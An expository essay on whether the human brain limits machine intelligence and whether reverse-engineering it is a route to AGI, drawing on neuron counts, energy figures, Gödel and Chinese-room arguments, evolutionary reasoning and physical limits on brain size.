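# The human brain as a limit on machine intelligence and as a model for building it

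## The two questions and the facts about brains they rest on

The human brain comes up in two separate arguments about artificial intelligence. One is about whether the brain marks the highest intelligence that a machine can reach. The other is about whether working out how evolution built the brain is a practical way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Both arguments start from the fact that the brain, a kilogram and a half of living tissue, can think.

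Whether the brain is close to perfect and whether to copy it are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Its design could be nearly perfect but too tangled for anyone to copy, or mediocre but still worth copying as perhaps the only working example. All four combinations of answers are possible, and each has a defender.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is both a limit on machine intelligence and a model for building it. If the brain were a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, hardware would keep improving for perhaps two decades after machines matched it. If the brain is close to the physical limit, AGI becomes feasible only near the end of Moore's law (the long trend towards more transistors on each chip), and it will look like a brain because energy-efficient intelligence does. Cannell argues that the brain is close to the limit,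 and tells anyone who wants benevolent AGI to "immediately drop everything and learn how brains work".

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, accepts a limit and rejects the model. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch* (2022), that AGIs and humans have the same range: given enough time and memory, people can understand whatever any other mind can. But studying neurons will not get anyone there. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) republished, Deutsch called building AGI a matter of philosophy, "not computer science or neurophysiology", because nobody yet knows how a mind creates new explanations. (Deutsch does grant that the answer must lie somewhere in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and so may come down to a single idea.)

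James DiCarlo, a neuroscientist at MIT, treats the brain as a model for machine intelligence but not as a limit on it. In *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (2018), he credits the success of machine vision to engineers and brain scientists working together, and sees "no limit" to what a deeper understanding of the brain's other algorithms could bring. The article is an opinion piece asking for funding, and its list of things no machine could do is now out of date. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, holds a more detailed version of this view. He thinks machines running brain-like algorithms could think much faster than people and copy themselves instantly, which is what worries him.

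Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks did much to found the present field, now holds neither view. At a panel of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, he called digital networks probably "a better form of intelligence", one that could not evolve because it needs so much energy. For fifty years he had expected AI to work a bit better whenever someone made it a bit more like the brain, but he told the panel that he no longer really believed this. His doubt is about what AI can still borrow from the brain, and he does not deny that the early borrowing paid off.

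### Three things "ceiling" can mean

These people do not all have the same limit in mind. At least three claims go under the word "ceiling".

The narrowest claim is that no brain made of neurons can be much better than ours. Neurons are poor components by engineering standards. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, described them as "low energy density devices", which restricts how much information they can carry and how cleanly. Because this claim is about neurons as a material, it doesn't apply to silicon.

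Another claim is that no machine can be more efficient than the brain, meaning that none can get more thinking out of each unit of energy, volume or data. Cannell's limit is of this kind, and so is Wang's. Using a new model of neural circuits, Wang (2026) concluded in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* that, after long evolution, the brain may have almost reached its limit of energy efficiency. Others dispute the claim. *Brain activity and cognition*, for example, puts neural processing still far from the thermodynamic minimum.

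The strongest claim is that no mind of any kind can be more capable than a human one. Only this claim describes a capability ceiling, meaning a limit that more energy or better hardware would not lift.

To see the difference between the two questions, suppose a mathematician needs a year to prove a theorem. At 20 watts, the mathematician's brain uses about 175 kilowatt-hours in that time.

- Only the claim about neurons is true: no bigger or better-bred brain could do the job much faster, but a chip does it overnight on 10 kilowatt-hours and goes on to theorems that no person could ever follow.
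- Only the claim about efficiency is true: an enlarged brain, too big for any birth canal, finishes in a month, and a data centre finishes in an hour and then moves on to theorems beyond any person. Neither can do the original job on less than 175 kilowatt-hours.
- Only the claim about capability is true: the enlarged brain finishes in a month and the chip gets by on a single kilowatt-hour, yet neither ever reaches a theorem that the mathematician could not also have reached, given enough centuries and enough paper.

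The last case works only because "capable" there means what a mind could eventually do. If speed counted as capability, a ceiling on all minds would also be a ceiling on enlarged brains, and the boldest claim would imply the narrowest. Deutsch says that the range of what minds can do cannot grow, but that speed and memory can, and that people could use any faster computer to speed up their own thinking. Patel objected that expanding a human brain may not be so easy. So even if Deutsch is right, a machine might do a year of first-rate work every hour. Most people would call that superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

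Published arguments also distinguish efficiency from capability. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) argues that superintelligence on present-day chips would need far more energy than civilisation can supply, but denies that it is impossible in principle. An efficiency limit raises the energy needed for a given amount of thinking, but how much energy to use is a separate choice.

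### The brain in numbers

The usual count is about 86 billion neurons, the cells that pass electrical pulses to one another. It has a thin base. The method behind it breaks brain tissue down into a soup of cell nuclei, so that researchers can count the nuclei bearing a neuronal marker in small samples and scale up. As Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out, the team that published the figure in 2009 had four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. Their mean was 86.1 billion with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is then

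86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4 billion,

or roughly 73 to 99 billion, where 3.182 is the multiplier that statisticians use for a sample of four. Another group applied the same method to five women aged 71 to 84 and got a mean of 67 billion, with an interval from about 61 to 73. Nobody has a clear explanation for the gap. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the familiar number all the same, though it was Lent's own group that had produced the lower count. Luckily not much hangs on this, since no argument about machine intelligence turns on whether the total is 70 billion or 90.

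Only about 16 billion of these neurons, 19% of the total, lie in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet that handles much of perception, language and planning. That figure, from the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, is also an average, and individuals varied by 100% or more in each of three counting studies.

Synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another, are even harder to count. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, list the human total as "TBD". A New Yorker profile of Hinton, which Chip Scanlan annotated for Nieman Storyboard, gives a hundred trillion connections or more. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, assumed 5,000 synapses for each of 86 billion neurons, or 430 trillion in total. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density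 of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, at which a cortex of about half a litre would hold some 330 trillion. "A few hundred trillion" is about as precise as anyone can be. The uncertainty matters because estimates of the brain's computing rate usually start from the number of synapses.

The whole brain runs on about 20 watts. Some authors use 10 or 12, partly because they count different things. By Wang's account of Ma and Guo's model, for example, only about 3 watts goes to computing and communication. The brain uses far less energy than machines do by any of these figures. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* puts the energy for training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run one brain at 20 watts for about 5,700 years. This comparison slightly overstates the machine's disadvantage, because engineers train a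 model once and can then run any number of copies, whereas every brain has to learn from the start.

Brains are also slow. Cannell puts a neuron's maximum firing rate at around 1,000 pulses a second and the top speed of signals along its axon, or output fibre, at 100 metres a second. Most neurons fire far less often, and Cannell estimates that the average synapse carries one signal every two seconds. Computer chips switch about a billion times a second, and their signals travel at roughly half the speed of light, so the brain is around a million times slower on both counts. It compensates by doing an enormous amount at once. Every synapse stores something and computes with it in the same place, while a conventional chip must keep fetching numbers from memory.

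### What artificial networks share with brains

An artificial neural network is a loose imitation of this arrangement in software. Each unit, or artificial neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each by a "weight", adds the results, puts the sum through a simple function (a common one turns negative sums into zero) and passes the answer on. Engineers stack the units in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The weights store whatever the network has learned, and large networks have billions of them or more.

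The weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically. Take a single unit with one weight of 0.5. Given an input of 2, it outputs 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is (3 − 1)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to the weight, here −8, which means that a slightly larger weight would make the error smaller. The program therefore raises the weight by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, to 0.9. The output is now 1.8 and the error is 1.44. Training repeats this over huge numbers of examples. Backpropagation finds the slope for every weight at once by working backwards from the output layer. For a language model, the right answer is at first the next fragment of some text that a person wrote; later stages of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

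Artificial neural networks resemble brains in a general way. In both, many simple units work in parallel, and learning changes the strength of the connections between them. According to DiCarlo, the layered networks that transformed machine vision in 2012 drew on measurements of the visual system.

Below that level, brains and artificial networks differ in many ways. Neurons send brief pulses, while most artificial units pass numbers. Brains are full of loops that feed signals back, whereas *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* describes large language models as mainly feedforward, with signals running one way through the layers. Hinton described another difference in the abstract for *Two Paths to Intelligence*, a 2023 public lecture for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A thousand copies of a digital network can each train on different data and average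 their weight changes, so that every copy gains what any one of them learned. Brains cannot share knowledge this way because each brain's connection strengths suit only its own cells. People can pass on some of what they know by teaching, which Hinton called "a slow and painful process", but the rest is lost when they die.

### What counts as understanding a brain

Whether the brain can serve as a model depends on what someone would have to understand about it. Most writers rely, knowingly or not, on a distinction from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at MIT and died in 1980. Marr held that any information-processing system can be explained at three levels. The top level is what the system computes and why. A shop till, for example, adds, because the price of two things together should be the sum of their prices. The middle level is the algorithm. The till might add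 digits from right to left and carry the ones, or use a quite different method in binary. The bottom level is the hardware, which could be cogs, transistors or an assistant's fingers. Someone who understands one level doesn't automatically understand the others, and could trace every cog in an old till without seeing that it was adding.

People who disagree about learning from the brain are often talking about different levels. A connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, describes the brain's hardware. Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain at that level, and Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation by how well it matches the brain's components and inner dynamics at a chosen level of detail. In principle, emulation could work without anyone learning the algorithm, just as a careful mechanic could duplicate the till. DiCarlo wants to learn the algorithms. Deutsch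 thinks the problem is at the top level, because engineers cannot write a program for creating explanations until someone can say what creating an explanation involves.

The levels also affect how big the job is. Byrnes, in *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*, called understanding the brain well enough to build AGI "dramatically easier" than understanding it in full. He likened the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognising network, which engineers do routinely without being able to say what most of the finished weights do. If Byrnes is right, people building AGI would need to understand only the brain's learning rule and the broad plan of its parts, and much of neuroscience could stay unfinished. But that assumes the learning algorithm is simple enough to separate from the biology it runs on, which nobody has yet shown for the human cortex.

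As of December 2026, the leading AI systems are large artificial neural networks, built without working out how the cortex computes. They work as agents on long technical tasks and do a growing share of AI research.

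## What the existence of the brain proves about machines

Cannell, Deutsch, DiCarlo, Byrnes and Hinton disagree about a good deal, but all of them think that a machine with general intelligence is possible. The simplest reason for thinking so is that brains exist. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. The brain produces general intelligence.
3. Whatever one physical system does, people could in principle build another to do.
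4. The brain gets by on modest resources, about 1.5 kilograms of tissue and 20 watts.

If the first three premises are true, AGI is possible. The fourth sets an upper bound on the weight and power it needs, since at least one arrangement of matter with the brain's weight and power supply is enough. The brain is in this sense an existence proof, a working example that shows a thing is possible. It doesn't show how to build AGI, when it might be built or how long the search might take.

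*From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) uses the argument in this limited way. No algorithm learns efficiently on every possible problem, so any fast learner must start with assumptions about the kind of world it is in. The paper calls the brain "proof that such a set of assumptions exists", but finding out what they are takes further research.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that the brain is a physical system, and none of the objections below depends on the existence of a soul. The brain does produce general intelligence, but a newborn needs about twenty years of company and schooling to develop it. Over those years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which is still modest but leaves out whatever evolution needed to produce a newborn.

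Most of the dispute is about whether people could build another system that does the same. On a weak reading, this means only that someone could arrange the same kinds of atoms in the same way. That is hard to deny, but a brain grown in a vat isn't what most people mean by a machine. The strong reading, that a programmed digital computer could do it, requires a further assumption. Bishop, a critic of the idea, traced this assumption in a 2020 article to Alan Turing's thesis that a universal computer can compute anything people would naturally call computable. If computers can adequately model the brain, the reasoning goes, then programmers ought to be able to make them act like minds. But Turing's thesis is about procedures that a person could carry out by following rules. It does not guarantee that a computer can reproduce the behavior of every physical object, brains included.

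Under the strong reading, the brain's 20 watts is also no longer an upper bound on the power a machine would need, because a computer that imitates the brain may need far more.

### Can a computer do what a brain does?

The best-known argument that no program can match the human mind comes from the philosopher John Lucas, who made it in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who revived it in 1989. It rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that, for any set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, one can write a sentence, G, that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this sentence". If the rules are consistent, they cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas and Penrose apply this to a program that is supposed to capture everything a human mathematician can prove. The mathematician can construct G for that program and see that it is true, but the program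 cannot prove it. They conclude that no program can capture everything a mathematician can do.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the program is consistent. The mathematician has shown only that G is true *if* the program never contradicts itself, and the program can prove this conditional statement too. To prove that G is true without the condition, the mathematician would have to know that a complete description of his or her own reasoning contains no contradiction. Nobody is in a position to know this, and since mathematicians sometimes believe false proofs, it may well be untrue. For the same reason, the argument does not apply to a machine that sometimes makes mistakes.

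Even if Penrose were right, most of the existence proof would still hold. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose leaves open that thinking is some sort of computation, though one that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a digital computer) could carry out. A machine that used the same physics as the brain could then think. But no experiment has shown a neuron doing anything that a Turing machine couldn't compute.

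*Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* (Kirkpatrick, 2025) offers a newer version of this argument, claiming that mathematicians deliberately made computability theory narrower than human thought and that they prove theorems outside the logic of artificial computers. Some true statements indeed cannot be proved from a given set of axioms. For example, Goodstein's theorem, about certain sequences of whole numbers, does not follow from the usual axioms of arithmetic, so mathematicians prove it from stronger ones. But a programmer can just as easily give a computer those stronger axioms. Thinking up new axioms is harder, but no theorem shows that a program can't do it.

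Programs also find proofs in practice. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes how AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached olympiad standard in 2024, tries to prove a theorem it has never seen. It searches a tree of possible next steps, and a longer search finds more proofs. When a long search fails, it generates variants of the problem and trains on those. This suggests that the limit Lucas and Penrose had in mind is far from everyday mathematics, though it doesn't refute their argument, which is about what a fixed system could never prove.

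In 1980 John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, raised a different kind of objection. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass questions under the door, and the man follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker would accept, without understanding any of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, just as simulating a storm on a computer doesn't make anything wet.

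Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese even though the man does not. The question of ability doesn't depend on whether they are right, because Searle's objection is about understanding and consciousness, and he grants from the start that the room's answers are good. A room that answered physics questions better than any physicist would be just as useful, or as dangerous, whether or not anything inside it understood physics. The storm comparison has the same limit. Although a simulated storm leaves the floor dry, a simulated addition gives the actual sum, and a proof or a plan is more like a sum than a storm.

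*Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, on The Brains Blog, distinguishes using computational models to study the brain from showing that neurons literally compute. It accepts the modelling but doubts the literal claim. For an engineer, a model that gives the right outputs is enough, whether or not neurons literally compute.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites the philosopher Ned Block's argument that a system could produce human-like outputs without genuine thought. Block's example was a machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so neither a brain nor a machine the size of a building could store all the replies. A machine of that size that can talk sensibly about anything must therefore be doing something cleverer than looking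 up answers, even if it feels nothing.

The view that intelligence needs a body, in its usual form, does concern ability. George and colleagues ask whether the nail is vertical or horizontal when Sally hammers it into the floor. People answer by imagining the scene, they argue, and most of what they draw on is in the visual and motor parts of the brain. Perhaps, then, a machine that has never seen or handled anything cannot have common sense. One reply is that language models trained largely on text now get such questions right, so text must carry more of this knowledge than the argument allows. A more basic reply is that a body is a physical system too. If intelligence needs eyes and hands, engineers can supply cameras and motors, or simulate them, and the parts list gets longer. (Some philosophers hold instead that *feeling* requires a living body, which is a claim about consciousness.)

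### From blind evolution to clever engineers

None of these objections shows that AGI is impossible. A bolder version of the argument goes beyond possibility and aims to show that AGI is within reach. Evolution produced intelligence without foresight and without trying to, so engineers, who have foresight and are trying, should be able to produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) traces this reasoning to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Moravec compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

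One form of the argument is that engineers could rerun evolution on computers, though by Shulman and Bostrom's estimate a straightforward rerun would be out of reach even after another century of Moore's law. The more promising form is about how difficult the problem is:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- So producing it was not extremely hard for evolution.
- So producing it is not extremely hard for engineers.
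- So engineers will probably do it before long.

Both of the middle steps need support. The step from evolution to engineers assumes that engineers are good at finding what evolution found, and the reason for believing this has to come from something other than evolution. Someone who is already confident enough in engineers' ability doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

A subtler problem is that we may not be able to tell how hard it was for intelligence to evolve just from the fact that humans did. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. In a big enough universe it still evolves somewhere, and the intelligent creatures there will find that their own planet produced intelligence. They would find the same if it evolved on every second planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody is around to notice the planets where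 intelligence didn't evolve.

Whether it really provides no evidence depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a thought experiment in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. A woman finds that her room is one of the first ten and has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

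Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random draw from all the people God created. A low room number was certain on heads and had a 1-in-100 chance on tails, so the probability of heads is now 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. If she also accepts the self-indication assumption, she should treat her own existence as evidence that many people exist. Before she saw the number, she should then have thought tails a hundred times more likely than heads. The low number cancels that advantage, so heads and tails are now equally likely.

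The self-indication assumption supports the evolutionary argument with almost no need for biological evidence, because there would be vastly more observers like us if intelligence evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on easy evolution. The assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many observers exist, provided the idea had any initial chance of being true. It has serious defenders, but it is weak support for the argument because it settles questions about biology and cosmology with so little evidence from either field.

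Under the self-sampling assumption, evolutionary history can still be evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Every observer will find that intelligence evolved in its own ancestry, so that fact tells us nothing, but an observer won't necessarily find intelligence in other lineages. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows parted from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch food from a tube. Coombs and Trestman (2025), in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, count three groups that evolved complex brains and cognition independently: vertebrates, the molluscs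 that include octopuses, and the arthropods, which include insects. These cases suggest that getting from a worm's nervous system to a clever animal did not take extraordinary luck, since otherwise we would expect it to have happened only in our own line.

That leaves two gaps. First, all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the neuron itself could have been the lucky accident. They may also have inherited some less visible piece of luck, just as eyes evolved many times but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Second, no other species has reached the human level. Perhaps the first to get there crowds out the rest, or perhaps octopus and crow brains work in ways that do not scale up, much as a chess program cannot grow into a general thinker.

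The timing of human evolution is evidence about how improbable this last stretch was. The physicist Brandon Carter supposed that intelligence requires a series of hard steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*. If there are many steps, the few planets that succeed should nearly all do so close to the end of their habitable period. Humans appeared with about a fifth of Earth's habitable period, 1.1 billion years, remaining. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, the chance of a successful planet finishing this early is 0.8⁷, or 21%. With twenty it would be about 1%. There were therefore probably only a few. On planets where all the steps happen, they tend to be evenly spaced, so it is unlikely that more than one occurred in the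 six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Carter's model also counts against the optimists. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, humans should have appeared much earlier than they did, and Carter himself concluded that intelligence is probably rare. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without destroying it, and the evidence supports them. That evidence makes a long chain of lucky accidents between the first nervous systems and human brains look unlikely, but it reveals much less about luck before that point or about how engineers compare with evolution.

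### A proof that learning cannot get there

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking is a form of computation, and so that AGI is possible in principle. They then quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who remarked that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Their claim is that no one can build a human-like mind by machine learning in any realistic amount of time, and they offer a mathematical proof.

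The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with what people do in them, with no errors in the data. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She knows that a suitable program exists and that it will fit in her computer's memory. The standard she has to meet is also very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the ones that a person might show in situation *s*. Her method only has to produce, with some non-negligible probability, a program *A* for which

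Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation and ε(*n*) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing scores 5%, and she passes by doing slightly better.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable, which means that the time it takes grows unmanageably fast as situations become more complex. They start from a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver is given strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must say which of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could feed it the labelled strings as if they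 were situations and behaviours, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh strings. If the best of them beat chance, a perfect program exists; if not, none does. This would solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly, so Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist, because the puzzle has no fast solution.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", and that people who think one is very human-like have not tested it hard enough.

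The trouble, as Guerzhoy (2024) notes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that the examples begin as human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works on data from any source a computer can efficiently sample. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that every fast learning method fails on *some* source of data, which computer scientists had known in rough form since the 1980s. Human behaviour is one particular source with a great deal of structure, such as the rules of chess that players' moves obey.

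Guerzhoy shows that leaving out that structure leads to false conclusions. If photographs replace situations and labels replace behaviours, the same steps would prove that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. Neural networks have done so since 2012. The steps would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

People can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so one might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour must include some unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the data include the written working, and that the task becomes artificial if they don't, like predicting someone's coded messages without the key. A sound proof would need to define "human-like" mathematically and allow for learning methods with built-in biases that happen to suit human behaviour.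 Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that such learning is feasible, so the question remains mathematically open.

Even a repaired theorem would only concern whether machines can behave like people. A machine could be better than any human at mathematics or engineering while behaving nothing like a person.

Every child learns to behave like a person in under twenty years, from a limited sample of other people's behaviour. The brain is therefore an efficient learner of actual human behaviour, provided that it starts with the right inborn leanings. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that finding those leanings is the intractable part. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), including van Rooij, had already argued something similar in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*. They examined three theories on which evolution gave the mind ways of making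 decisions with little computation, such as a toolbox of rules of thumb. They proved that the task each theory leaves to evolution is itself intractable, so crediting evolution only moves the difficulty. But intractability proofs allow for the hardest cases of a problem, and the case that evolution faced on Earth may not have been one of them.

Guerzhoy's later paper turns this into a dilemma. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that problems of this kind have no fast solution, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Suppose that, if the conjecture is true, producing creatures with human-level language is intractable. A physical process on Earth produced them anyway, so either the conjecture is false or humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident that only the creatures it produced could observe. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the conjecture. Anyone who prefers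 the accident returns to Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and has to place most of the luck either before the ancestors of octopuses and people diverged or in the last stage of evolution toward humans, which no other animal has completed.

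## Physical limits on brains made of neurons

The brain may show the limits of general intelligence as well as prove that it is possible. In 1995 Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick argued in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* that a brain like ours stops gaining much from extra size between 10 and 20 centimetres across. They concluded that people are "at, or near, the capability limits that a neuron-based system allows". In 2011 the journalist Douglas Fox asked several neuroscientists about the idea for his Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence*. The neuroscientists took it seriously, although Simon Laughlin of Cambridge, whose work on noise and energy in neurons provides much of the evidence, expected diminishing returns and doubted that there was a hard limit.

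Neither article sets a limit on machine intelligence. Cochrane and colleagues expected computers to rival people soon, because chips were improving quickly and brains were not.

Between diameters of 10 and 20 centimetres, a sphere's volume grows eightfold. A sphere 10 centimetres across holds about 520 cubic centimetres, not much more than a chimpanzee's brain, while one 20 centimetres across holds about 4,200, three times as much as a human brain. A sperm whale's brain is larger still. It weighs about 10 kilograms, according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (Karbowski, 2014), and would make a ball 26 centimetres across. Since brains that large clearly can work, the argument has to be that a bigger brain wouldn't think much better.

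### Why bigger brains get slower

Cochrane and colleagues measure intelligence by how many stored memories a brain can compare with its present situation in a given time. On this definition, a signal has to be able to reach any synapse quickly. Each synapse on the way costs about 2 milliseconds, and distance costs time too. If every element connects to *I* others, reaching any one of *M* elements takes about log *M* / log *I* steps. Extra connections reduce the number of steps, but they also take up room and so lengthen the journey. Cochrane and colleagues worked out three designs for a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses and signals that travel at 10 metres a second:

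| Connections per element | Steps | Time spent at synapses | Diameter of brain | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 1.25 cm | 1 ms |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10 ms | 10 cm | 10 ms |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 2 ms | 100 m | 10,000 ms |

The design with 10,000 connections roughly matches the human brain, and it is the fastest because neither kind of delay dominates. When the wiring and the signal speed were varied together, performance peaked at about twice the present human brain volume, and the human brain performed 20 to 30% below that peak.

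The wiring takes up so much room because fast axons have to be thick. If a brain doubled in length, breadth and height, every connection would be twice as long, and signals would have to travel twice as fast to arrive in the same time. In a bare axon, speed grows with the square root of diameter, a rule set out in *Simulation insights on the compound action potential in multifascicular nerves*. Doubling the speed therefore takes four times the diameter and 16 times the cross-sectional area. Since the axon would also be twice as long, its volume would grow 32-fold, while the brain's would grow only eightfold. Doubling an axon's width also doubles its energy use but makes it only about 40% faster, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Fox.

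(The square-root rule may be too harsh on the thinnest fibres. *An Optimized Structure-Function Design Principle Underlies Efficient Signaling Dynamics in Neurons* cites evidence that speed in very fine bare axons of vertebrates rises in direct proportion to diameter.)

Many long-distance axons are coated in myelin, a fatty insulation that lets them carry signals about ten times faster at the same width. Their speed is proportional to their diameter, so in the doubled brain they need to be only twice as thick to keep signal delays the same. Each is also twice as long, so its volume grows eightfold, exactly as much as the brain's. This leaves no room for extra fibres, so the larger brain offers little benefit.

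Real brains mostly tolerate the delay. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most axons are about as thin in large brains as in small ones, and that large brains add only a few thick ones. Large brains also divide the cortex into more specialised areas, with dense wiring inside each area and few long connections between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Fox that this specialisation, which people often take as a mark of intelligence, is largely a way of coping with size.

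Even so, wiring takes up a growing share of the brain as brains get larger. White matter, which consists mostly of long myelinated axons, makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's, according to *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014). It would take up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Hofman estimates that processing power peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human volume, because the cortex and its wiring then begin to take space from other parts, such as the cerebellum and brainstem. But this estimate extrapolates well beyond the human brain, the largest primate brain measured, and assumes that thinking suffers as soon as the other parts start to shrink. Hofman also says that it holds only if the brain's basic design stays the same.

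In *Cerebral cortical processing time is elongated in human brain evolution* (2022), Itoh, Konoike and colleagues measured a delay that comes with larger brains. They played sounds to 18 people, a chimpanzee, seven rhesus monkeys and four marmosets, and timed a particular electrical response of the cortex. It came after about 100 milliseconds in people, 60 in the chimpanzee, 50 in the rhesus monkeys and 40 in the marmosets. The length of the route to the cortex couldn't explain the human delay, which matched the number of cortical neurons more closely than the size of the brain. With only four species, that match is weak evidence. People had the slowest response but are the most intelligent of the four species, so response speed is a poor measure of intelligence. Itoh and colleagues suggest that slower processing may help people follow speech, because it takes in a longer stretch of sound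 at once.

A bigger gap, which Cochrane and colleagues acknowledge, is that their definition leaves out how good the brain's algorithms are. A brain of fixed size and speed could still get better at choosing which memories to compare, but their model provides no way to estimate how much.

### Heat, food, birth and noise

Heat is less of a problem for a larger brain than the blood vessels that carry it away. Karbowski finds that blood flow keeps the cortex well below the 43 to 44°C at which damage begins. Cochrane and colleagues found that heat alone would not limit the brain's size until it was about ten times as wide, even though they assumed that the brain gives off 50 watts, more than twice the usual figure. Blood vessels fill about a fourteenth of the brain now, and their share doubles with each doubling of the brain's diameter, so after three doublings they would take up more than half.

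Food was probably a tighter limit in the past. The brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's resting energy, and in newborns it uses 65%. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* proposes that a neuron uses about the same amount of energy in every species, so twice as many neurons would need twice as much food. Doubling the neurons in a human brain would therefore take an extra 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day. That is a lot for an ape that spends most of the day looking for fruit, but not for a person with easy access to food. Whether food limited brain size even in the past is disputed. In an earlier model, limited foraging time capped the number of neurons our ancestors could feed. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* argues that this model relied on ten non-human primates with mostly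 plant-based diets and did not account for the greater amount of meat and fat that early humans ate.

A large head is hard to deliver through a pelvis built for walking upright. Hofman doubts that this sets the limit on brain size, since the brain could do more of its growing after birth. A caesarean section also avoids the birth canal.

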